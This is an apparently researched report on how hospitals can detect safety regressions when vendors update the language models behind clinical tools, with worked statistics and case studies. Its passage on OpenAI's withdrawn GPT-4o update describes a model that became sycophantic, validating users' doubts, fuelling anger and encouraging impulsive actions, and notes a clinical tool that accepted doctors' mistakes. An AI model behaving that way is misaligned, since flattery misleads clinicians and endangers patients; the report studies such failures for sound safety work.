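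One pilot in New York produced 2.9 million records in eight months, which shows that hospitals can keep such logs on a large scale. But none of the pilots traced an incident report to a particular version of a language model, and the San Diego model filled in a quality measure rather than drafting notes for patient care.

Noori and colleagues write that a health system can adopt MedLog without coordinating with vendors, by recording calls to the model as they pass through its own software. That would suit a platform such as ChatEHR. With a finished product, the vendor's servers may call the model directly, and then the hospital can record only what the vendor passes on. Noori's coauthors include people from Epic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, but the paper doesn't commit those companies to supplying the records.

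Privacy and storage are further obstacles. A full log contains patients' information, so the hospital has to protect it as carefully as the medical record. MedLog allows hospitals to save space by keeping detailed traces for only a sample of cases, and to collect more after a major update. If a hospital keeps traces for a random 10% of drafts, it has only a one-in-ten chance of having the trace for a draft that someone later reports.

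Busy staff can't be expected to look up the model version when they file an incident report. It would be simpler for a "report a problem" button beside each draft to attach the log record's identifier. But a pharmacist who notices a wrong dose in the signed note won't have seen the draft, so the note would have to include the identifier too.

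## Safety regressions after vendor updates

When incident reports name the model version, a hospital can investigate whether the latest update made the tool less safe. The overall error rate isn't enough to determine this, because a new version can make fewer errors in total and still get a dose wrong that the old version got right.

A safety regression is a harmful error that a model's new version makes and its old version did not, or that the new version makes more often. Finding one requires running both versions on the same cases and comparing the results case by case.

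### What an average hides

Suppose that clinicians check a summary tool on 500 stored cases, and an update raises the share it gets right from 92% to 94%. The old version was right 460 times and the new one 470 times, a gain of ten. But the update may have fixed 25 cases and broken 15:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 445 | 15 (newly broken) |
| Old version wrong | 25 (fixed) | 15 |

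The same averages would fit an update that fixed ten cases and broke none, or one that fixed 40 and broke 30. Two simple measures show the difference:

cases whose result changed = (25 + 15) ÷ 500 = 8%

previously correct cases that the update broke = 15 ÷ 460 = 3.3%

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and "negative flip rate" for how often this happens.

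The team can judge whether the new version is better overall by checking how evenly the 40 changed cases divide, as in the silent comparison of two versions described earlier. This is called McNemar's test. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would still occur about 15% of the time, so the rise from 92% to 94% is only weak evidence of improvement.

The test also gives every case the same weight. It is more useful to sort the cases by what could go wrong and compare the versions within each group. The 500 cases might divide like this:

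| What the case tests | Cases | Old version right | New version right | Fixed | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses and history | 200 | 180 | 192 | 15 | 3 |
| Follow-up plans | 150 | 137 | 142 | 8 | 3 |
| Drug doses and allergies | 100 | 97 | 90 | 1 | 8 |
| Headings and format | 50 | 46 | 46 | 1 | 1 |

In the drug group, the update broke eight cases and fixed one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. A hospital that looked only at the total would approve an update that had probably made the tool worse at reporting medication. A team that checks many groups will see some uneven splits by chance, so it should choose the critical groups before testing.

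The test is little help with rare errors. If fewer than six cases change, the result can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even when every change is for the worse. A clinician should therefore read every newly broken case that could harm a patient, regardless of the test result.

Random variation complicates the comparison. If 100 of the 500 cases are difficult enough that either version gets them right in only 90% of runs, a team that runs each version once will see about nine cases that look newly broken and about nine that look fixed, although nothing has changed. Repeated runs reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the new version makes a dangerous error on a case in one run out of five, a team that runs that case five times still has a 33% chance of never seeing the error.

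A vendor update can raise a model's overall score while lowering its scores in some specialties. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,665 medical questions in Swedish. Between the July and October versions of Claude 3.5, the overall score rose from 69.7% to 75.2%, but the score for emergency medicine fell from 94.6% to 90.7% and the score for general medicine fell from 96.0% to 93.1%. In those two subjects, the October version must have missed at least 37 questions that the July version had answered correctly.

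The overall rise came almost entirely from a set of translated research questions, which Moëll and colleagues consider the least reliable part of the benchmark because many models tend to answer "yes", the most common correct answer. Without that set, the average would have fallen by about 1.5 points. Some of the lost marks may reflect formatting errors rather than gaps in medical knowledge, since the benchmark counted any answer in the wrong format as an error. Moëll and colleagues conclude that hospitals will probably need to run benchmarks before updating a model.

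### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that a model can get worse at a task. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were, so guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. On the same questions, the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

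The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, averaging 638 characters. The June version did not follow the instruction and averaged about four characters, usually just "No". Without the instruction, the two versions were closer in accuracy, at 59.6% for March and 51.0% for June.

An earlier draft of the study had tested only prime numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) showed was misleading in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tested 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". In a test that uses only primes, this change in the default answer looks like a collapse in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities, which come from its long and expensive main training, and its behavior,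 which companies regularly adjust afterwards with cheaper training. They argue that the study showed a change in behavior but no evidence of lost capability.

The revised study added 500 non-primes, and the March version still did much better. But many of those numbers were easy, such as even numbers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out any number with a factor below 30, so both results can be right. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, also rejected the simple story that GPT-4 was getting stupider. He said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether these models are getting better or worse.

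The distinction matters to engineers repairing a product, because a new prompt may be enough if the model still has the ability, but it makes little difference to a patient whose summary is wrong in the meantime. In another of the 2023 tests, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the programs worked. The model had become better at programming, but its new formatting would break any software that ran its output directly. A discharge summary tool could break similarly if its software expected the follow-up plan under one heading and the new model used another.

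GPT-4 was also tested on a US medical licensing exam, where its score fell from 86.6% to 82.4%. More changed than the 4.2-point drop suggests, because 12.2% of its answers were different. Chen and colleagues note that the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones. Their figures imply that it gave wrong answers to between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions after the earlier version had answered them correctly.

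The two versions of GPT-4 had separate dated names, so a developer who pinned the March version would have avoided the June changes for as long as OpenAI offered that version. Medical research has often ignored such differences. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026), a letter about a review of language models in mental health, points out that "GPT-4" referred to several systems over the period the review covered. The review's combined result for GPT-4 may not describe any one model that a clinician could use. A hospital that relies on published studies has the same problem unless the studies give the model's version and date.

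### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The standard tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

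A more agreeable model in a clinical tool might accept a doctor's mistake instead of questioning it, as the tool in the Kenyan clinics sometimes did. Doctors' ratings might not reveal the problem, because people tend to like being told they are right.

The update probably didn't reach most of the products that hospitals buy from vendors. Those products usually call a model through the provider's programming interface (API). Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported at launch that the new version was available only in ChatGPT. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, the ordinary model name in the API, "gpt-4o," still pointed to a version from August 2024.

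Hospitals could still have received the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in two ways. Some vendors may have used the API name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which, according to OpenAI's documentation, pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using. They could have received the sycophantic version if OpenAI switched the name to it before withdrawing the update. OpenAI had also updated that model a month earlier, and Willison (2025) complained that the release notes were a single tweet. Hospitals could also have received the sycophantic version through ChatGPT itself, which some buy for their staff. In its account, OpenAI refers only to "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" and doesn't say whether business customers received the update.

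A similar mistake could spread further now. In May 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API at the same time, under the same name, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI also says it updates the name "chat-latest" to point to the newest model in ChatGPT for individual subscribers and for Business and Enterprise users. A hospital with a ChatGPT subscription for its staff may therefore get such changes when the public does.

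### Trying to predict which cases will break

Testing would take less work if testers could predict which cases an update was likely to break. In August 2026 Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six pairs of older and newer models, including Llama 3 and 3.1, using exam questions, mathematics problems and short programming tasks. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older model in one pair correctly answered the blue whale, but the newer one chose the howler monkey.

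In five of the pairs, the two versions were close enough to resemble an ordinary update. Every newer model scored higher on average, but on one set of programming tasks, each failed at least 8% of the tasks its predecessor had solved.

Sheng and Lu tried several signals of regression, such as how confident the new model was in its answer and how much its probabilities differed from the old model's. None worked best for every task and every update. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence was a good sign of regression, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 among the questions in one exam that the old model had answered correctly. But a hospital using a tool on new patients doesn't know which drafts the old version would have got right. When they included all the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not much better than chance.

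The old model's confidence didn't reliably predict which cases would break after the update. On multiple-choice questions, it had often been unsure of the answers that the new model got wrong, but on one set of programming tasks, its confidence did almost nothing to predict which ones would break. A summary is more like a program than a multiple-choice answer, because one mistake anywhere in it can matter. If summaries follow the same pattern as those programming tasks, a test made up only of difficult cases would miss regressions in routine ones.

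In one test, sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model repaired 40% of the answers the update had broken, but it gave no clear overall benefit because it also discarded correct answers from the new model. Only one of the paper's three examples showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

These were small models with seven to nine billion weights that anyone can download, and none of the tasks was clinical. The larger models in hospital products might behave differently. Hospitals also couldn't use most of the signals, because they depend on internal numbers that commercial providers don't reveal. The practical alternative is to run a large and varied set of cases on each new version.

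### Pinning, testing, release and rollback

Pinning a model version allows time to test the next one, but it doesn't protect against faults in the systems that run the model. *Test Before You Deploy* cites Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse without any change to the interface. One of them, a routing fault, affected up to 16% of requests.

Tests therefore need to continue between updates. Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, sent the same 240 prompts to three AI services every week for ten weeks, and people rated the answers. One service stayed stable, one improved and one became markedly less accurate about halfway through. In the service that declined, an automatic filter flagged 1% of answers to sensitive questions as unsafe at first, then 3%, and later 1% again. This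 rise is weaker evidence than the fall in accuracy, because it amounts to only about one answer among the 40 sensitive questions asked each week. Wiese could not determine why the service had changed.

A **regression suite** is a fixed set of cases that the team reruns on every new version. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends writing down what the product must do before choosing the cases. For a discharge summary tool, the rules might require every summary to include recorded allergies, give doses that match the chart, and use the right heading for each section. The team then groups the cases by risk, runs each one several times, records the prompt and model version, and compares each group's results with that group's limit.

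The researchers tried this on several Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Results were stable for tasks involving databases and passwords, but tasks that required a strict output format often failed. One model wrapped its answer in extra information, and another wrote in the wrong programming language. For some prompts, the answer passed every check in one run and failed in another. The trial was small and the team checked the answers by hand, so the results are better evidence of the types of failure than of how often they occur.

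A hospital tool needs the same tests when its vendor changes the prompt or the retrieval software. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* adds the reference documents that the software searches to this list. If the team changes only one of these at a time, it can tell which change caused a regression.

The test suite detects only the kinds of error it covers, as OpenAI discovered with sycophancy. The team should add a test case whenever staff report a new type of error, and experts should also read some of the new version's output without a checklist.

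Before seeing the results, the team decides what would stop an update. It might require every group to stay above its limit and forbid any new failure that could seriously harm a patient. Good results elsewhere shouldn't offset a breach of either rule. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a similar approach to judging AI systems, which treats the most serious harms as fixed limits and compares costs and benefits only among systems that stay within them.

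A test can't stop a release if the team uses it only for information. Until the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress. Afterward, it promised to treat hallucination and other behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly. Someone also needs the authority to block a release when testers have doubts but the scores look good.

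A hospital can roll out an update that passes testing in stages, starting with a small share of users, often after running it alongside the old version with its output hidden from them. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 drafts a week and the update raises the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%. If the new version writes 5% of the drafts in the first week, about two of those 50 drafts will contain a serious error. If it wrote all 1,000, about 40 would.

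Giving an update to a small group first limits the harm but also provides little evidence. The old version would have produced about one serious error in 50 drafts, so two errors from the new version would not reliably show that it is worse. The first stage is therefore best at catching obvious failures, such as empty drafts or missing sections, and staff need to check a larger sample before everyone gets the update. They also need to compare the drafts with patients' records, since OpenAI's small trial failed partly because it measured whether users liked the answers.

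If an update causes harm, the vendor rolls back to the previous version. OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on a Friday and was sure by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A hospital producing 1,000 drafts a week would have received more than 500 from the faulty version between Friday and the end of the rollback.

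Restoring the old version doesn't correct notes that doctors have already signed. The hospital needs a list of the drafts that the faulty version wrote so that staff can recheck them. An emergency prompt change can also cause new errors, so the team should run at least the most critical test cases before using one. Once the provider has retired the old model, the vendor can't restore it and needs another tested model or a way to switch the feature off.

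### Hyperscribe and the risk of refusing updates

None of the comparisons so far tested a finished clinical product before and after an update. A regression in such a product might never become public, because vendors of ordinary scribes have no general duty in the United States to publish their test results, and incident reports seldom include the model version. The most detailed figures here come from Canvas Medical, a vendor that makes a record system and an ambient scribe called Hyperscribe, which turns a consultation into chart entries such as diagnoses and prescriptions. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests each new version.

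Canvas started with 823 cases, 736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic. For each case, two clinicians independently read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five draft notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. Each then wrote a rubric listing what a good note for that patient must contain, with more marks for more important items. Canvas accepted a rubric only if an LLM judge, scoring each note three times, always gave the best one a higher mark than the worst.

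The team generated ten notes per case with each version of Hyperscribe, five using OpenAI's models and five using Anthropic's. The LLM judge then scored the notes against the rubrics. The lower quartile is the score that a quarter of the results fell below.

| Main change in each version | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
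| Stricter data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Notes processed section by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Three rounds of engineering had left the median almost unchanged, but it rose by more than 11 points with the newer models. The lower quartile rose even more, from 58.5% to 81.0%. A customer that had refused the newer models to avoid regressions would have kept a scribe that left out or got wrong far more of what clinicians wanted in the notes.

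The table also shows that scores can decline with little change in the median. In the second and third versions, the median fell by only 0.4 points in total, but the lower quartile fell by 4.2. A release gate based only on the median would probably have passed both versions.

The paper doesn't report how many cases got worse when the models changed. Scores still varied widely with the newer models, so some notes did badly. The clinicians wrote their rubrics after looking at drafts from existing versions, so the rubrics may miss new kinds of mistakes, such as an invented symptom that nobody thought to prohibit. The lead authors work for Canvas, which paid for the clinicians' time, and nobody outside the company has repeated the tests. The results are good evidence that newer models can greatly improve a scribe, but they don't show that the update caused no safety regressions.

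Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics, including training, or just over an hour per case. Once the rubrics were finished, testing each new version cost about $3,600 in computing, mostly to generate the notes. Anyone using the rubrics as a regression suite would still need clinicians to update some as medical practice changed and to read the notes that scored badly.

Careful testing can also harm patients if it delays an improvement. Suppose the current version of a scribe makes serious errors in 5% of drafts and the new one in 3%. For a hospital with 1,000 drafts a week, an eight-week delay means 160 extra drafts with a serious error. If the new version's rate were 7%, releasing it without a test would add 20 such drafts every week until someone noticed. The hospital can't know whether the update is better or worse until it has test results, so having a test suite ready when the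 update arrives protects patients in both cases.

A vendor can put off changing models only until the old one is retired. When Shah, Hines and colleagues wrote their paper, Hyperscribe ran on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since given two months' notice that it will retire several models, including Sonnet 4.5. Canvas already has the cases and rubrics to test a replacement, but a vendor without them would have two months to do the work that took the clinicians 919 hours.

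## Would a hospital notice an unsafe update?

Canvas tests each version of its scribe before customers get it. A hospital whose vendor doesn't do this, or doesn't share the results, has to rely on its own checks to catch a safety regression. Those checks will work only if six things are true:

1. The hospital learns that the product has changed, or can detect the change.
2. At least one of its tests covers the ability that got worse.
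3. Staff check enough cases for the fault to appear.
4. The grading has stayed constant, so that a worse score means a worse product.
5. Someone with the authority to act sees the result.
6. All this happens before the fault reaches many patients.

If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ = 0.53). At 80% each, all six would hold 26% of the time. The conditions aren't really independent, because a hospital with a good contract probably has better staffing too. An alert pharmacist can also sometimes make up for a missing test. Still, a hospital can meet most of the conditions and miss the fault.

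An invented case makes the conditions easier to judge. A hospital discharges 2,000 patients a week and uses a language model to draft their summaries. Of these patients, 5% go home on an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, with a date on which to stop taking it. After a hip replacement, for instance, a patient may need the drug for only a few weeks, and taking it for longer adds a risk of bleeding. The old version of the tool always included the stop date. The new version leaves it out of 2% of these summaries and is otherwise as good as before:

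faulty summaries per week = 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 2

### Knowing that something changed

In the United States, a vendor usually has to announce a new model only if the contract has a notice clause, and the model's provider may change it without telling the vendor. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model on a provider's servers. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the next token. They found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers they contacted said they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply.

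Most of the changes affected models with downloadable weights, and none of OpenAI's own 19 endpoints seemed to change. But two of the suspected changes were on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the researchers watched only four endpoints. One involved GPT-4o, the model behind the summary tool in Groningen. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, so nobody knows whether any of the 37 changes made a model less safe.

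Detecting a hidden change is cheap. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. Their method needs probabilities that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large gateway returned. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only ordinary answers. It sends 800 short requests and compares the spread of answers with that of an earlier set. In controlled tests with hourly checks, it detected a different model, a newer version or compressed weights at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

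A hospital usually can't send test messages directly to the model inside a finished product, but it may be able to rerun a few stored charts through the product every night and compare the drafts. This would also detect changes to the vendor's prompt or retrieval software, which a monitor connected only to the model would miss. An alarm from either method means only that the output has changed. In the case of the missing stop dates, an alarm would give the hospital a reason to run a proper test.

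Many hospitals have no alarm for errors even in their ordinary record systems. Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, interviewed 25 staff at three Sydney hospitals about errors that arise from the design or use of the electronic record. Most said it was front-line clinicians who found these errors. A pharmacist on the system's support team said, "You don't have anything that can alert you."

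### Testing the right ability

A regression suite can contain thousands of cases and still not include one in which a stop date matters. *Test Before You Deploy* reports this weakness in its own suite. The researchers wrote prompts for the failures they anticipated and had no systematic way to tell what they had left out. Engineers testing ordinary software have established methods for choosing cases, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range, but there is no agreed equivalent for open-ended text.

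A hospital can start with what its pharmacists already know about which drugs do the most damage when a dose or date is wrong. Anticoagulants would be high on their list. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on new cases as well as on the fixed set. New cases give the team some chance of finding a fault nobody predicted, although the chance is small if the fault is rare.

The team also has to measure dangerous errors separately, because they can become more common even as an accuracy score improves. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. Before the test, a radiologist marked every answer option that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on it. Choosing a wrong option with that mark counted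 as a high-risk error.

The researchers also counted "dangerous overconfidence", meaning wrong and clinically risky answers that a model gave consistently when asked the same question many times. They kept the questions and scoring the same and varied the information that the models received:

| Information given to the model | Correct answers | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
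| Results of a single search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A short explanation by a radiologist who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

A vendor could easily replace a single search with a multi-step one and truthfully announce that accuracy had improved. Over the 200 questions, the average model would get about four more right, but it would also give nearly five more answers that were wrong, risky and consistent. Rerunning the questions to check for disagreement would not expose many of these errors, because with the multi-step search the models were almost as consistent on high-risk errors as on correct answers.

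The distracting sentence had a similar effect. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, which a hospital might well accept, but high-risk errors rose by about a third and dangerous overconfidence by nearly half.

With the multi-step search, the share of answers that contradicted the radiologist's explanation fell from 11.7% to 9.0%, while high-risk errors rose by less than one percentage point. The study is weak evidence about how often real updates cause harm, because it used text-only exam questions and compared ways of supplying information rather than successive versions of a product. But it shows that better accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer dangerous errors, so accuracy can't be the only test. Wind and colleagues recommend measuring safety again on the hospital's own cases before calling an upgrade safer.

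An accuracy score would be even less useful for detecting the missing stop dates. If each summary contains 30 facts, the new version leaves out two of the 60,000 facts in the week's summaries.

### Checking enough cases

Suppose that the hospital already reads a random 100 of its 2,000 summaries each week. On average, this check will find a missing stop date once in ten weeks:

expected faults found per week = 100 × (2 ÷ 2,000) = 0.1

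If two summaries a week are faulty and checks find an average of 0.1 of them a week, there is a 37% chance that ten weeks of checks find none. Staff reports do no better if staff report one fault in twenty, which is also 0.1 a week. In those ten weeks, 20 patients will have gone home with a faulty summary.

One in twenty is an assumption, but it may be close to the real rate. Kinlay and colleagues cite an earlier study at two hospitals, which found that staff had noticed only 13% of 493 system-related errors. At 13%, staff would notice a missing stop date about every four weeks, and they wouldn't report every one they noticed.

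The first discovery may not make anyone suspect the update either, because one missing date looks like an ordinary slip. If it took three discoveries, the random check and staff reports together would need about 15 weeks, and 30 patients would be affected by then. A control chart of all serious errors would be no help, because if the normal rate was 2%, this fault would raise it only to 2.1%.

A targeted test is far more effective. The hospital takes the charts of 150 past patients on anticoagulants, runs them through the new version before release, and looks for the stop date in each summary:

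chance of at least one missing date = 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95

So 150 well-chosen cases have about a 95% chance of showing the fault before it reaches a patient. Checking one date in each of the 150 summaries is also manageable. It takes just over six hours at two and a half minutes per statement, the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study.

The 95% figure holds only if the stored cases resemble current ones and reviewers catch every missing date. The team won't find the fault if the tool drops the date only when a doctor has written "for six weeks" instead of a calendar date, and the set has no such notes. If reviewers overlook half of the missing dates, the chance falls to 78%. The old version may also have omitted dates. At a rate of 0.5%, it would produce at least one omission in 150 cases about half the time, so the team would have to run both versions and compare them.

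Anticoagulants are also just one of the dangers. A hospital that tested 20 equally important items, with 150 separate cases for each, would need 3,000 cases and about 125 hours of checking for every update. In practice it would need fewer cases, because one patient's chart can test several items at once, such as a stop date, an allergy and a pending test result.

### Grading by the same standard

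With thousands of cases to grade, a hospital will probably use an LLM judge. A new version of the judge may be harsher or more lenient, as in Sunkavalli's essay study, or it may stop telling good work from bad. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that after an upgrade from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the new judge gave the same score to 93% of a set of proposals. With a judge like that, a hospital's scores would stay steady no matter how bad the summaries became.

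*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns the remedy described earlier, regrading a fixed set of old texts, into a continuous check. The current judge regularly regrades stored items that already have human scores while it grades new output. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the drift in all 60 runs. It was right in 110 of 120 runs when Li made the grading instructions stricter.

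These tests used chatbot answers and summaries of online posts, not medical records. If the scores for the stored items and the new output shift at about the same time, the method attributes the shift to the judge, because a changed judge makes the other scores unreliable. So if a provider updated both the product's model and the judge in the same week, a real regression could go unnoticed until someone regraded the output. This is another reason to use a judge from a different provider.

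Human graders also differ. In the radiology study, a second radiologist independently relabelled all 865 answer options and agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The second was generally more likely to call an option high-risk. If one of them graded the old version in spring and the other graded the new version in autumn, the hospital could see a large change in dangerous errors that came entirely from the difference between the two radiologists. The same people should grade both versions at the same time, without knowing which is which.

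The stop-date test is less prone to this problem than a test of whether a diagnosis is dangerously vague, because two readers will seldom disagree about whether a summary contains a date.

### Reaching someone who can act

Parkview Health, an 11-hospital system in the American Midwest, had a fault with its infusion pumps after software upgrades. The pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, normally receive their settings from the electronic record. According to Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, staff reported that the infusion rate had suddenly stopped filling in. Early questions about recent upgrades to the pharmacy and record systems did not resolve the problem. Pump data then showed 80 to 90 failures in the previous two months and more than 900 in the first two weeks of the current month. An investigation confirmed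 that the upgrades had caused the fault, and a fix soon followed.

Staff could see this fault, and it happened hundreds of times a week, yet it took data to start an investigation. Two missing stop dates a week would be much easier to dismiss. Encouragingly, people acted quickly once they had the evidence. Parkview already had automatic reports, a nurse whose job included reviewing them, and a committee that discussed them every month.

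Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish overseeing single outputs, which a clinician can correct on the spot, from overseeing patterns across outputs, which may require redesigning or retraining the system. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. A doctor who signs discharge summaries is in this position. She can add a missing stop date for her own patient, but she can't see the other summaries or change the model.

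Hospitals can fix much of this themselves. *AI in Long-Term Care* points out that even a valid alert gives little protection if nobody is responsible for responding to it. A hospital could decide in advance that any newly missing stop date in the test set puts the update on hold, and name the person who enforces that rule. The hospital also needs a contractual right to delay updates. Without one, the only option may be to switch the tool off, and a manager will hesitate to lose 2,000 summaries a week because of two bad ones.

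### Acting before many patients are exposed

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) studied an older kind of software, which gives clinicians alerts and reminders. They found that malfunctions were common, often lasted a long time, and were sometimes caused by software upgrades. Malfunctions that stopped alerts from appearing were particularly hard to detect.

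Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* describes a failed alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alert reminded doctors to order the thyroid tests needed by patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. It stopped working when the drug's internal code changed in another system. In a survey for the same research, 93% of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction in clinical decision support software.

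A missing stop date is just as easy to overlook, and such omissions can build up. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which analysed investigations in the US veterans' health system, describes a faulty printer that left more than 1,000 letters about test results unprinted. In another case, an upgrade to the record system lost patients' recall appointments.

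A staged release would probably miss this fault, even with the preset stopping rules that *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests. If the new version wrote only 5% of the summaries, it would cover about five patients on anticoagulants a week and omit one stop date every ten weeks. The hospital would almost certainly see no problem in the first stage and would then release the update to everyone.

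The targeted set is therefore the only one of these checks with a good chance of finding the fault before patients are affected. To do that, the hospital needs advance notice of the update and access to the new version. A hospital that gets neither can run the same 150 cases once a month. An unannounced update would then be in use for about two weeks, on average, before the next test. About four patients would receive a faulty summary in that time, compared with 20 in the ten weeks that a random check needs to find one fault.

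### How other faults would show up

Different faults call for different detectors. The table assumes that the hospital uses all four methods competently.

| Fault | Targeted test before release | Random weekly check | Staff reports | Automatic monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop date missing from 2% of anticoagulant summaries | Very likely to find it, if the set includes such patients | One fault found in ten weeks | One report in ten weeks | May show that the output changed, but not how |
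| Sudden gross failure, such as blank summaries | Finds it at once | Finds it at the next check | Probably within hours | Probably within minutes |
| Slight change of tone | Finds it if reviewers compare versions side by side | Likely to miss it | A few complaints, perhaps | Good at detecting it |
| Weaker refusals | Finds them with a set of requests that the tool should refuse | Likely to miss them | Unlikely | Can count refusals, but not judge the answers |
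| Errors in one language | Finds them with cases in that language | Likely to miss them | Unlikely if staff can't read the text | Weak if it combines all languages |

**A sudden gross failure** is the easiest to catch. If an update left every summary blank, the invented hospital would produce nearly 300 blank summaries on the first day, and doctors would complain after the first few. Simple statistics would catch it too. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites research in which six statistical methods all identified the known malfunctions in four decision support systems. People had already discovered those malfunctions, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the methods would catch faults that nobody had noticed.

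**A slight change of tone**, unlike the missing stop date, affects nearly every summary but does little harm in each. A reviewer who compared 20 pairs of summaries from the old and new versions would probably see it, but someone reading a single summary would have no reason to object. Most changes of tone don't matter clinically, but a change in how certain the text sounds can. If the new version writes "pneumonia" where the old one wrote "probable pneumonia", the next doctor may stop looking for another cause. A monitor that measures only how much the wording has changed can't distinguish this from a harmless change of style.

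**Weaker refusals** mainly affect chat tools. A hospital might want its tool to refuse to calculate a child's chemotherapy dose and send the user to a pharmacist instead. Users rarely make such requests, so a random sample of conversations could easily include none. Staff are also more likely to complain about a tool that refuses too often than about one that has started answering requests it should refuse.

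Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure for this. The team stores a fixed set of requests, records whether each version answers, declines or refers the user to a person, and calculates how often the outcome changes:

behavioral drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests

If 12 of 200 outcomes change, the drift is 6%, and someone reads those 12. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure will miss cases where both versions answer but the new answer contains a dangerous dose, so the team has to check the content separately.

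Refusals and other safety behavior can also improve. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) found that models had become more resistant to questions designed to provoke unsafe advice.

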